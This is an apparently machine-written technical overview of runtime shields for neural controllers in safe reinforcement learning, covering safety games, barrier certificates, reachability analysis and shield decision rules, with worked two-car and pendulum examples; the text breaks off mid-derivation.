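# Runtime shields for neural controllers in safe reinforcement learning

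## The control loop, the shield and what counts as unsafe

A runtime shield is a small program that runs beside a machine's main controller and checks each action before the machine carries it out. If the shield cannot show that the action is safe, it substitutes one that it can show is safe. Engineers mostly pair shields with neural controllers, which are neural networks that have learned by trial and error to steer a physical system such as a drone or a car. Even if such a network steers very well, there may be no proof that it will never crash. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) tried the leading verification tools of the time on neural controllers that had to stay safe indefinitely and found the tools inadequate. They instead left the network unchanged and verified a much simpler program that could overrule it.

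### The loop and how a network learns it

A controller works in a loop. At fixed intervals it receives the current state, a list of numbers describing the system at that moment, and returns an action, which stays constant until the next interval. For an inverted pendulum (a rod balancing on its lower end, the stock example of the field) the state consists of the rod's angle and its angular velocity, and the action is the push that keeps it upright. Physics supplies the next state. Zhu and colleagues approximate it as

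s′ = s + f(s, a) · Δt

where s is the state, a the action, f the rate at which the state changes under that action, and Δt the interval, 0.01 seconds in their simulations. Then the loop starts again from s′. A rule that assigns an action to every state is called a policy, and a neural controller is a policy in the form of a network.

Nobody writes this rule by hand. The designer supplies a reward function r(s, a), which scores each action in each state, and reinforcement learning searches for network weights that make the expected total

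r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

as large as possible. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, trained their controllers with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, a popular algorithm for actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle. It trains a second network to estimate the long-run reward of a given action in a given state, and then nudges the controller's weights in whatever direction raises that estimate.

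Safety usually enters the total reward as a penalty, which other rewards can outweigh. Suppose a controller loses 100 points for a crash and 1 point per run for driving cautiously. A controller that drives boldly and crashes once in 200 runs loses half a point per run on average, so it scores better than the cautious one. With a larger penalty, bold driving still scores better if crashes are rare enough. Discounting also weakens later penalties. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, a penalty 500 steps ahead shrinks to less than 1% of its full value, and at 0.01 seconds a step that is only five seconds away. Because training consists of finitely many runs of finite length, a fatal starting position may never come up. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore warn that penalising unsafe actions gives no guarantee of safety, even once the controller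 has stopped exploring and only takes the actions it rates best.

Shi and colleagues measured how often trained controllers fail when nothing supervises them. They tested controllers for eight simulated systems, including pendulums, a quadcopter, self-driving cars and a line of four cars. They ran each controller 1,000 times from random starting states, for 5,000 steps per run. On average, 7.9% of runs violated the safety specification, and the rate for individual systems ranged from 0.7% to 18.2%.

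A high average score does not show that a policy is safe. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) examined policies with nearly the maximum average return on CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The policies were decision trees, which are easier to analyse than neural networks. They tried to prove that each policy would stay safe for 200 steps from every permitted starting state. No policy passed, and for one the proof reached only step 27. A failed proof may be a false alarm, however, because the method overestimates which states the system can reach. Average safety measures have the same weakness as average scores. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out that a policy can keep its mean safety cost within the permitted budget and still exceed it in the worst tenth of its episodes.

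### Two places to put a shield

A shield therefore works without the reward. It uses a separate statement of what must never happen and a model of how the system moves to block unsafe actions while the loop is running. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning from earlier work on reactive systems and described two places in the loop where a shield can sit.

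In preemptive shielding, the shield at every step removes the available actions that could lead to a violation, and the controller picks from the rest. In post-posed shielding, the controller picks an action first, and the shield replaces it only if it is unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) still uses this division, under the names pre-shield and post-shield, and gives braking as a simple example of a replacement action.

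The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield is largely practical. A pre-shield leaves the final decision with the controller, but the learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions, which is awkward when the action is a real number with infinitely many possible values. A post-shield overwrites the controller's unsafe actions, so it can be added after training is finished. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the controller needs no information about the shield, which is convenient for anyone who buys a network and cannot retrain it. However, a finished network does not learn from being overruled, so it will propose the same action the next time it receives the same state.

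Zhu et al. and Shi et al. both put the shield after the controller. When the shield replaces the network's action, it uses one from a backup controller, typically a linear function of the state variables, which is simple enough to verify. Each time step with such a replacement counts as one intervention.

A shield should also leave the network alone whenever it can. Alshiekh and colleagues call this minimum interference, and a shield that comes close to it is called permissive. Minimum interference is desirable because the backup, which is used because it can be proved safe, generally controls the system less well than the network. In both groups' experiments, the backup took longer to bring the system to rest.

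### Unsafe, recoverable, certified

The designer specifies a set of unsafe states, such as two cars touching or a pendulum lying on its side. A shield that waited for one of these would always be too late, so it must also recognise states from which an unsafe state can no longer be avoided. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car one metre from the kerb at 80 km/h, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, makes the same point about robots, where distance to an obstacle is a poor guide to safety unless the speed, heading and motor limits are also known.

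The more important set is therefore the recoverable states, from which some controller could avoid every unsafe state forever. Suppose a car is doing 20 m/s behind another doing a steady 10 m/s, and the rear car can brake at no more than 2 m/s². The gap closes at 10 m/s. Full braking takes five seconds to remove that difference, during which the gap shrinks by 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 metres. A state with a gap of 20 metres is therefore not recoverable, because the collision can no longer be prevented even though the cars are still well apart.

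The figure of 25 metres depends on the car in front keeping its speed. If that car may brake just as hard as the rear car until it stops, the rear car needs 100 metres to stop and the front car only 25, so the gap has to exceed 75 metres. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that make this kind of worst-case assumption throughout. They treat the surroundings as an opponent in a game, and count a state as safe only if the controller can keep meeting the safety requirement whatever the opponent does. Which states are recoverable therefore depends on how the surroundings are modelled as well as on the car.

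The third set, the certified set, is the one the shield uses. It contains the states for which there is a proof that the backup controller will keep the system safe. Every certified state is recoverable, since the backup is itself a controller that avoids disaster. But some recoverable states may not be certified, because the backup may be less capable than the best possible controller, and because the proof method may miss states that the backup can keep safe. In the example with the steady car in front, a backup that brakes at only 1 m/s² needs 10² / (2 × 1) = 50 metres.

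| Gap, closing at 10 m/s | Unsafe (cars touching)? | Recoverable (full braking, 2 m/s²)? | Certified (backup braking, 1 m/s²)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 m | no | yes | yes |
| 40 m | no | yes | no |
| 20 m | no | no | no |
| 0 m | yes | no | no |

Most of the difficulty is in the row for 40 metres, where a good driver would still stop in time but the shield has no proof of that. It will therefore override any action that leads there from the certified set. Zhu and colleagues say that when the predicted next state falls outside the certified set, they don't know that disaster would follow, but they can't prove that it wouldn't. In their pendulum example, the rod was allowed to swing up to 90° either way, and the certified set was substantially smaller than that range, though in simulation the network stayed inside it and the shield never had to act. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical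 Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of how self-driving cars prepare for emergencies, describes the same shortfall as the general rule for any shield built around one fixed backup.

Terminology varies between authors, which makes the papers harder to compare. Könighofer and colleagues use "safe" for what is called recoverable above, or "winning region" when they use the terms of game theory. Control engineers often say "viability kernel", as in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The most confusing usage is in model-predictive shielding, where "recoverable" refers to the states that one particular backup policy can recover from, a set much closer to the certified set.

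Whether an intervention was needed depends on the neural controller, which is not part of the definition of any of the three sets. At 40 metres from the car in front, one network would brake hard and stop in time, while another would carry on for a second too long and crash. In this same state, an override would be unnecessary for the first network but would prevent a crash with the second. Shi and colleagues therefore define an intervention as necessary if the system would have gone on to violate the specification without it.

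### The platoon

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) models a platoon, a line of cars that follow one another automatically at short, regulated distances. The front car drives freely. Every other car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead, and the gap between them. Once a second it chooses to brake at 2 m/s², hold its speed, or accelerate at 2 m/s². Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. Each following car is trained to minimise the sum of its gaps over a 100-second episode.

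Minimizing that cost conflicts with the safety rule, because the best controller drives up to the smallest safe gap and stays there, at the edge of the region where it can still stop. That edge shifts whenever either car changes speed, and a small error in judging it is enough to trigger the shield. A car in the middle of the line also has a car behind it, whose braking it does not control.

In other versions of the task, one network controls all the cars. Shi and colleagues used a single controller with seven inputs and four outputs for a four-car platoon, and Zhu and colleagues used one network for an eight-car platoon with sixteen state variables. The eight-car network failed in 40 of 1,000 runs without a shield, yet the shield intervened 1,080 times when it was in place. Zhu and colleagues reported that after a correction the network would propose another unsafe action at the next step,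 and the shield had to correct it several more times until the cars reached a situation the network could handle.

They attributed this to faults in the network rather than to an overcautious shield, and added that every state in which the shield had intervened was "indeed unsafe". The cars cannot have been touching in those states, since the shield had prevented that. The phrase could mean that no controller could have prevented a crash, that this network would have crashed, or only that the proof no longer guaranteed safety. The eight-car platoon therefore leaves open why one correction so often leads to the next, and how many of those corrections the cars needed.

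## How the set of safe states is computed

How often a shield intervenes depends largely on the set of states it treats as safe. Ideally, this is the full set of recoverable states. An engineer can compute that set by hand for a few simple systems, but usually an algorithm must compute either the full set or a smaller one that it can prove safe. The methods differ in how much of the recoverable set they leave out and in how many state variables they can handle. A two-car model with an exact solution makes them easier to compare.

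### Two cars

One car follows another that keeps a steady speed. The state consists of the gap d, in metres, and the closing speed w, which is the rear car's speed minus the front car's, in metres per second. The closing speed is always an even whole number. Once a second the rear car changes it by −2 (braking), 0 or +2 (accelerating), and during that second the gap falls by the mean of the old and new closing speeds:

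w′ = w − 2, w or w + 2

d′ = d − (w + w′)/2

A collision occurs when the gap d is zero or less. Because w is even and changes in steps of 2, it never changes sign within a second, so the gap cannot fall below zero and rise back above it between two checks. The model simplifies the platoon model of Brorholt and colleagues, in which the car in front also brakes and accelerates.

If w is zero or negative, the cars are not approaching each other, and the rear car avoids a collision simply by holding its speed. If w is positive, the best it can do is brake until w reaches zero, which takes w/2 seconds. The gap shrinks by w − 1 metres in the first second, by w − 3 in the next, and so on down to 1. These odd numbers add up to w²/4. Any second spent not braking would leave a smaller gap and a higher closing speed, so no other plan does better. The recoverable states are therefore

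d > w²/4 if w is positive, and d > 0 otherwise.

At a closing speed of 10 m/s the limit is 25 metres, the same figure as in the earlier braking example.

Braking never leads out of this set. If w is positive, one second of braking gives w′ = w − 2 and d′ = d − w + 1. Since d > w²/4,

d′ > w²/4 − w + 1 = (w − 2)²/4 = w′²/4.

If w is zero or negative, braking widens the gap by at least a metre. "Always brake" can thus serve as the backup controller for every recoverable state. Control engineers call a set like this controlled invariant, meaning that some action can always keep the system inside it (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*).

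The steady front car makes the model easy. Barkai, Kreiss and colleagues (2026), in *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway*, solved the harder case in which the vehicle in front may brake at any moment. They had small rail pods in mind, which join a moving line at low speed and cannot reverse. In the worst case the front pod brakes to a standstill, and the follower's best reply is to do the same. While both are braking equally hard, the difference between their speeds stays constant. Once one has stopped, the difference shrinks to zero without changing sign. The gap therefore either only grows or only shrinks, so it is smallest at the start or at the end. A collision is avoidable exactly when

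gap ≥ minimum distance + max(0, (v² − u²)/(2a))

where v is the follower's speed, u the front vehicle's speed and a the hardest braking. For the speeds and braking in the earlier example, the last term gives the same 75 metres. The closing speed alone no longer settles the matter: at 30 and 20 m/s the cars also close at 10 m/s, but they need 125 metres. *Cooperative look-ahead control for fuel-efficient and safe heavy-duty vehicle platooning* (2015) had already defined a safe set for two neighbouring trucks in this way, with bounds on how hard each truck might be able to brake.

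### Safety games

Most systems do not yield such a formula, but if the model has finitely many states, an algorithm can find the recoverable ones by elimination. In the game described earlier, the controller picks an action, and the environment then picks one of the next states the model allows. The controller loses if it reaches an unsafe state.

The algorithm starts from W₀, the set of all states that are not themselves unsafe. It removes every state in which each available action would give the environment a way out of W₀. The remaining states form W₁, and the same procedure on W₁ gives W₂. In general,

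Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ with at least one action whose possible next states all lie in Wₖ.

Because there are finitely many states, some round eventually removes nothing. The remaining set W is the winning region. From any state in W, the controller has an action that keeps it in W, so it can stay safe forever. From a state removed in round k, the environment can force a violation within k steps.

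The elimination is easy to follow in the two-car model because the current state and the controller's action fully determine the next state. A state remains after a round if the gap between the cars is larger than the distance in metres given in the table.

| Closing speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m/s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
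| 4 m/s | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 m/s | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 m/s | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 m/s | 0 | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 |

At 10 m/s the first round removes gaps of up to 9 metres, because the gap shrinks by 9 metres in the next second even if the car brakes. After five rounds every limit equals w²/4, and a sixth round would change nothing. Stopping after three rounds would be a mistake, because a gap of 23 metres at 10 m/s would still count as safe even though a collision within four seconds is already certain.

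The winning region also determines the allowed actions, which are those whose possible next states all lie in W. At 40 metres and 10 m/s, the rear car may brake or hold its speed, but it may not accelerate, because it would then be 29 metres away at 12 m/s, a speed at which it needs more than 36 metres. Brorholt and colleagues call this rule the most permissive shield. It is unique and allows every action that at least one correct shield would allow. The rule does not determine which safe action replaces a forbidden one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that a post-shield built on the most permissive rule interferes as little as possible, whichever safe strategy supplies the replacements.

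Alshiekh and colleagues worked through a more realistic game with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Combining the valve rules with the water model gives a game of 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank from 94 litres to 100. This limit comes from eliminating states backwards from the overflow and was not written into the specification.

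Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that their shield interferes as little as possible, given its model of the environment. Whenever the shield blocks an action, there is some environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which that action could lead to a violation no matter what the controller did next. The shield may still block actions that would be safe in the actual environment. For example, water might be flowing out of the tank, so that opening the valve at 94 litres would have done no harm.

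Still, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out, a shield of this kind never blocks a controller that already satisfies the safety specification. An intervention therefore proves that the controller alone is not safe in the model. In the two-car model, which has no opponent, an action that leaves the winning region makes a collision certain. None of these claims holds for a shield that defends a smaller set.

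The property also depends on requiring absolute safety. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive if the specification only limits the probability of a violation. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, the controller can choose a fatal action after either result, and the probability of failure must be at most one half. A controller that chooses the fatal action only after heads meets the limit, as does one that chooses it only after tails. A shield that interferes with neither must permit the action after both results, so a controller that always chooses it fails every time. The shield cannot block only this last controller because, after heads, it cannot observe what the controller would have done after tails.

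The main drawback of safety games is their size. If each variable takes 100 values, a model with two variables has 10,000 states and one with eight has 10¹⁶. Brorholt and colleagues say that the computation needed to produce a shield grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Continuous quantities such as angles also have to be divided into cells before the game can be solved.

### Barrier certificates

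A barrier certificate avoids listing the states. It is a function E that assigns a number to each state, and it comes with a particular backup controller. Zhu and colleagues require three things of it:

1. E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
2. E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
3. E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 whenever the backup controller takes the system from s to s′.

Together these conditions guarantee safety. Consider any run s₀, s₁, s₂, … under the backup controller from an initial state. E(s₀) ≤ 0 by the second condition, and E never increases from one step to the next by the third, so E(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every time t. Every unsafe state has a positive value by the first condition, so no sₜ is unsafe. The argument covers runs of any length and requires no simulation. It also works from any starting state with E(s) ≤ 0, even one outside the initial states. The set of all such states is the certified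 set. If the model includes bounded disturbances, such as a road that curves unpredictably, the third condition has to hold for every disturbance within the bounds.

The two-car model has a simple certificate. If the gap is a whole number of metres, it stays one, and for the backup controller that always brakes one can take

E(d, w) = w²/4 − d + 1.

In a collision, d ≤ 0, so E is at least 1. Under braking, the new value of E is (w − 2)²/4 − (d − w + 1) + 1, which simplifies to its old value. If the initial states have gaps of at least 30 metres and closing speeds from 0 to 10 m/s, E is at most −4 there, so all three conditions hold.

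This certificate covers every recoverable state when the closing speed w is positive, but misses some when w is negative, because squaring w discards its sign. For example, a gap of 20 metres that is opening at 10 m/s gets the value 6, so this recoverable state remains uncertified. Replacing w with max(w, 0) would fix this, and the formula of Barkai and colleagues contains a maximum for the same reason. But the function would then not be a polynomial, and Zhu and colleagues search only among polynomials.

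The search starts from a template, a polynomial with unknown coefficients that contains every product of state variables up to a chosen degree. The three conditions are linear in these coefficients, so any weighted average of two valid certificates is also valid, and efficient convex solvers can do the search. To show that a polynomial is never negative, the solver tries to write it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y². A failed search does not show that the backup controller is unsafe, because the chosen degree may be too low and some polynomials that are never negative cannot be written as sums of squares.

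As variables are added, the number of coefficients grows much more slowly than the number of cells in a grid. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients for two variables and 4,845 for the sixteen variables of the eight-car platoon. Degree eight would need 735,471 for the platoon. Zhu and colleagues' verification of the platoon took about three minutes at degree two and nine at degree four, but found no certificate within two hours at degree eight. Degree two was too low for their pendulum and self-driving car, and those searches also ran out of time. The degree affects both whether the search finds a certificate and how much of the recoverable set that certificate can cover.

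### Finding a backup controller along with its proof

A certificate needs a backup controller to certify. Zhu and colleagues obtain one by imitating the network with a much simpler program, usually a single linear formula. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick an initial state that no certificate covers yet and draw a region around it, at first large enough to contain all the initial states.
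2. Fit a linear formula that imitates the network on runs starting in this region.
3. Search for a barrier certificate for the formula. If the search fails, halve the radius of the region and return to step 2.
4. If it succeeds, store the formula and its certificate. Return to step 1 unless the certificates now cover every initial state.

Step 2 fits the formula's coefficients using a score computed over simulated runs. Each state in a run lowers the score by the distance between the formula's action and the network's, and by a large fixed penalty if the state is unsafe. The algorithm tries a small random change to the coefficients in both directions, compares the two scores and moves the coefficients towards the better one. Because the formula controls the system during these runs, it is fitted to what the network would do in the states the formula reaches, which may differ from those the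 network would reach.

Zhu and colleagues demonstrate the whole procedure on the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear system. Its state is a position x and a velocity y, and its equations are

ẋ = y

ẏ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

where the dots denote rates of change and a is the action. A run may start anywhere with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and neither variable may leave the range from −5 to 5. The algorithm first happened to pick the starting state (−0.46, −0.36). After shrinking the region it found the formula a = 0.39x − 1.41y and a certificate E₁ of degree four. This certificate did not cover all the initial states. One of those it missed, (2.249, 2), became the centre of the next attempt, which produced the formula a = 0.88x − 2.34y with a certificate E₂. Putting three initial states into the two published polynomials gives, approximately:

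| State (x, y) | E₁ | E₂ | Formula that takes over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−0.46, −0.36) | −665 | −611 | the first |
| (2.249, 2) | +1,129 | −164 | the second |
| (−2.5, 2) | −62 | +104 | the first |

Together, the two certificates cover all the initial states, though neither does so alone. The final backup program uses the first formula wherever E₁ ≤ 0, the second wherever only E₂ ≤ 0, and aborts elsewhere. Switching between formulas never takes the system outside the union of these two regions. The second formula keeps E₂ at or below zero, and if the system enters the region where E₁ ≤ 0, the first formula takes over and keeps it there.

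Such combinations of formulas are common in the experiments. A pendulum that had to stay within 23° of upright needed three formulas. The cart with a pole and the four-car platoon each needed four, while the eight-car platoon needed only one. The algorithm is not guaranteed to finish, because the regions may keep shrinking forever, but it finished on all fifteen benchmarks.

The method never computes the full recoverable set, so it cannot show whether the states that the eight-car shield avoided were unrecoverable or just not proved recoverable.

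### Starting from a linear-quadratic regulator

Zhu and colleagues imitate the network, even though it cannot be trusted, because training a linear controller directly can fail. For a pendulum with a weak motor, direct training failed despite much tuning, while imitation quickly found a formula that worked. Shi and colleagues object that imitating an unsafe network may reproduce its unsafe behavior. They start instead from a linear-quadratic regulator, a classic design in control engineering, and never use the network while building the backup.

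The regulator requires a linear model of the system. Shi and colleagues obtain one by nudging each state variable and each action slightly and recording how the rate of change responds. The model has the form f(s, c) ≈ As + Bc, where c is the action and A and B are constant matrices. The regulator then minimises the total cost

Σ (sᵀQs + cᵀRc)

over all future steps. The matrix Q sets the price of straying from the target state, and R the price of strong actions. For a linear model, the best action is always a linear function of the state, c = −Ks. The matrix K follows from a recursion that works backwards from the future, much as the safety game does, except that it adds up costs where the game eliminates states.

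This cost function has no term for unsafe states, so an optimal regulator can still overshoot a limit on its way to the target. Shi and colleagues therefore compute the regulator's maximal output admissible set, the set of all starting states from which the regulated system stays within its limits forever.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a cart has position x and velocity v, the position must stay between −10 and 10, and the controller c = −x − 2v adjusts the velocity once a step. Then

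x′ = x + v

v′ = v + c = −x − v

and one step later the position is x′ + v′ = 0, where the cart stays. The limit on the present position requires |x| ≤ 10, and the limit on the next one requires |x + v| ≤ 10. Looking further ahead adds nothing, so these two conditions define the entire set. The state x = 8, v = 5 is within the limit now but leads to position 13, so it is not in the set. If runs may start with both x and v anywhere between −6 and 6, the corner (6, 6) leads to position 12 and is a counterexample.

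For larger systems the method is the same. At each step into the future, a solver looks for the state that satisfies all the earlier conditions and exceeds the next one by the most. If no state exceeds any condition at that step, the set is complete. Because the model and the limits are linear, each search is a linear optimisation problem, which standard software solves quickly. Any initial states outside the completed set are counterexamples. Shi and colleagues then run the controller from those states, adjust its coefficients to raise the reward the system earns, and compute the set again.

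The pendulum starts within 20° of upright and must stay within 30°. The regulator's first formula was −1.90175022η + 0.99975035ω, where η is the angle and ω the angular velocity. Its set of safe states did not include the corner of the initial states at 20° and 20° per second. After several refinements, the formula became −1.91256926η + 0.98893131ω, and the set covered every initial state. Both coefficients fell by 0.01081904, so the refinement seems to add the same number to every coefficient instead of adjusting each separately. If so, it searches along a single line and could miss safe controllers that a wider search would find.

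The search for the set may also never end, in which case the method produces no shield. This did not happen in any of Shi and colleagues' eight systems. The admissible set has an advantage over a barrier certificate because it contains exactly the states that the given controller could keep safe in the model. However, the model is a linear approximation, so for a system like the Duffing oscillator, where the x³ term matters far from the centre, the proof would apply to a simplified system. Shi and colleagues use the set only to verify the backup controller; the finished shield does not check whether a state belongs to it.

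### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The safety game only sorts states into winning and losing. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability gives each state a number, the smallest safety margin that lies ahead if the controller does its best and any disturbance does its worst. It begins with a function ℓ(s) that measures the present margin, such as the distance to the nearest unsafe state, and is zero or negative in unsafe states. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, write the calculation in discrete steps. At the last step K the value is V(s, K) = ℓ(s), and before that

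V(s, k) = min( ℓ(s), max over actions, min over disturbances, of V(s′, k + 1) ).

The worst margin ahead is thus either the present one or the worst one after the next move, whichever is smaller.

In the two-car model, the margin is the gap d between the cars. At 10 m/s, the value is d for a horizon of zero seconds, then d − 9, d − 16, d − 21, d − 24 and finally d − 25 as the horizon lengthens. The rounds of the safety game give the same numbers. A car 40 metres behind at that speed has a value of 15, which means that it will come no closer than 15 metres if it brakes at once. A state is recoverable if its value is positive once a longer horizon no longer changes that value.

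For continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, give it as

∂V/∂t + H(s, ∇V) = 0, where H(s, ∇V) = max over actions, min over disturbances, of ∇V · f.

Here f is the rate of change of the state, and ∇V · f is the rate at which the value changes as the state moves. The controller maximizes this rate and the disturbance minimizes it. A solver starts from V = ℓ and works backwards in time on a grid of states. After each step it keeps the lower of the old and new values, so a state marked unsafe stays unsafe. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force a failure within the horizon whatever the controller does.

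If the grid is fine enough and the horizon long enough, the states outside the tube are all the recoverable states. Derajić calls this the largest safe set that a filter can enforce under the model's assumptions. It does not depend on a particular backup controller or on the degree of a polynomial, so it avoids the main reasons a certified set leaves out recoverable states.

The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does in the safety game. Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables. Until recently even small problems took seconds to minutes, so engineers computed the set in advance and the robot looked it up. Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors that can recompute the set while the robot is moving. With four variables and 31 grid points along each, about 920,000 cells, recomputing takes 16 milliseconds. With 51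 points along each it takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times the interval between decisions for a robot that decides 30 times a second. Weekly and Bayen say they only "move the constants" and have not changed the exponential growth.

A grid with 31 points along each of the eight-car platoon's sixteen variables would have about 7 × 10²³ cells. Even if each cell took no longer to process than in Weekly and Bayen's four-variable calculation, the whole grid would take about 400 million years.

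One way around this is to split the system into parts that barely affect each other. *Safe Platooning of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles via Reachability* (2015) did this for lines of drones, bringing real-time computation of four-variable sets within reach and making six-variable sets tractable. Another way is to replace the grid with a neural network that approximates V. Feng and colleagues train their network backwards from the final time, one time segment at a time, and report accurate results on problems with up to 80 variables. The 80-variable problem is about reaching a target, while their benchmark for pure avoidance is a quadrotor at a gate.

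A learned value function is quick to query but, as Weekly and Bayen note, harder to certify. A shield that relied on it would depend on another unverified network. Feng and colleagues make dangerous errors rarer, though still possible, by training the network with a larger penalty for rating a state as safe when a simulated run from it fails than for the opposite mistake.

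## How the shield checks and replaces an action at each step

The certified set and the backup controller are ready before the machine starts. At each step, the shield has one control interval to check the network's action and, if necessary, replace it. Most of the rules for doing this have a proof that the network and the backup together stay safe if the model is correct. The rule of Shi and colleagues takes much less computation but has no such proof.

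### Predicting the next state

The shield of Zhu and colleagues receives the current state s and the network's proposed action a. It then works as follows:

1. Predict the next state s′ with the model.
2. Evaluate the barrier certificate at s′. If E(s′) ≤ 0, execute a.
3. If E(s′) > 0, execute the backup controller's action for s.

In the two-car model, E = w²/4 − d + 1. Suppose the gap d is 40 metres and the closing speed w is 10 m/s. If the controller chooses to accelerate, E would be 8 at the next step, so the shield makes the car brake instead. If the controller chooses to hold its speed, E would be −4, so the shield allows the action.

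The proof is an induction over time steps. The system starts in an initial state, where E ≤ 0. Suppose E(s) ≤ 0 at some step. If the machine executes the network's action, the shield has already checked that E(s′) ≤ 0 for the next state s′. If it executes the backup's action, the certificate guarantees that E does not rise. Either way, s′ is in the certified set, which contains no unsafe states.

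This argument holds for any network, even a badly trained or malicious one. An engineer can therefore keep a network when the task changes and replace only its shield. Zhu and colleagues did this after lengthening the pole on the cart, making the pendulum heavier or longer, and adding an obstacle for the self-driving car. The old networks failed between 3 and 203 times in 1,000 runs of each changed task, and new shields prevented these failures. Computing a shield took 239 to 581 seconds, while training one of these networks took at least 1,500.

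The argument assumes that the system goes where the model predicts. Zhu and colleagues warn that their prediction formula can be inaccurate for highly nonlinear systems. If disturbances act on the system, E must be zero or less at every state they could produce, not just at one predicted state. If something pushes the system out of the certified set anyway, the proof no longer applies.

### Comparing the action with the backup's

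Shi and colleagues do without both the prediction and the polynomial. Their shield computes the action K(s) that the linear backup would take and compares it with the network's action c:

if |c − K(s)| > λ, execute K(s); otherwise execute c.

For the quadcopter, K(s) = −0.48η − 1.29ω, where η is the attitude angle and ω the angular velocity, and the threshold λ is 0.59. At η = 0.5 and ω = 0.2, the backup's action is about −0.50. The shield would let an action of 0 through but replace an action of 0.2.

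The backup's proof covers a linear model of the system and assumes that the backup chooses every action, but under the shield the network chooses most of them. Each of the network's actions may differ from the backup's by up to λ, and nothing checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe from the resulting state. The induction therefore fails whenever the system executes the network's action.

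Small deviations from the backup action are harmless in some systems. The cart in the earlier example had to keep its position between −10 and 10, and its backup was c = −x − 2v. If the network's action differs from the backup action by e, the position two steps later is exactly e. Any threshold up to 10 is therefore provably safe, while a threshold of 12 would let the network drive the cart to position 12. This proof treats the network as a bounded disturbance. Shi and colleagues instead tuned λ in simulation, looking for a value that gave no violations and few unnecessary interventions.

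With the tuned thresholds, none of the eight systems violated its specification in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the combined system is safe. If one run in 333 failed on average, 1,000 runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures. Randomly chosen starting states may also miss a rare dangerous one.

Random trials can miss unsafe behavior. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 controllers to steer past obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a formal verifier found inputs on which each would behave unsafely.

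The choice of threshold strongly affects safety. When Shi and colleagues replaced their tuned thresholds with random ones, 11.7% of runs ended in a violation, compared with 7.9% for the networks without any shield. Since a very large threshold would switch the shield off and a threshold of zero would keep the verified backup permanently in control, some values in between must have made the system less safe than either controller alone. When they kept the tuned thresholds but did not refine the backup, 4.3% of runs ended in a violation.

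### Finding the nearest safe action

Both of these rules discard the network's action entirely, even when a small change would be enough. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections and does not depend on one particular backup controller. It is a function h that is zero or positive on the protected set, so its sign convention is the opposite of a barrier certificate's. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

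An action u is allowed in state x if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the set, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary not at all. The filter then chooses the allowed action closest to the network's. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) writes this as

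minimise ½‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where u₀ is the action that the original controller proposes. If ḣ depends linearly on u, this is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that software can solve quickly.

Consider a continuous version of the two-car model, in which the rear car chooses any acceleration u between −2 and 2 m/s². With h = d − w²/4 and a positive closing speed,

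ḣ = −w − wu/2.

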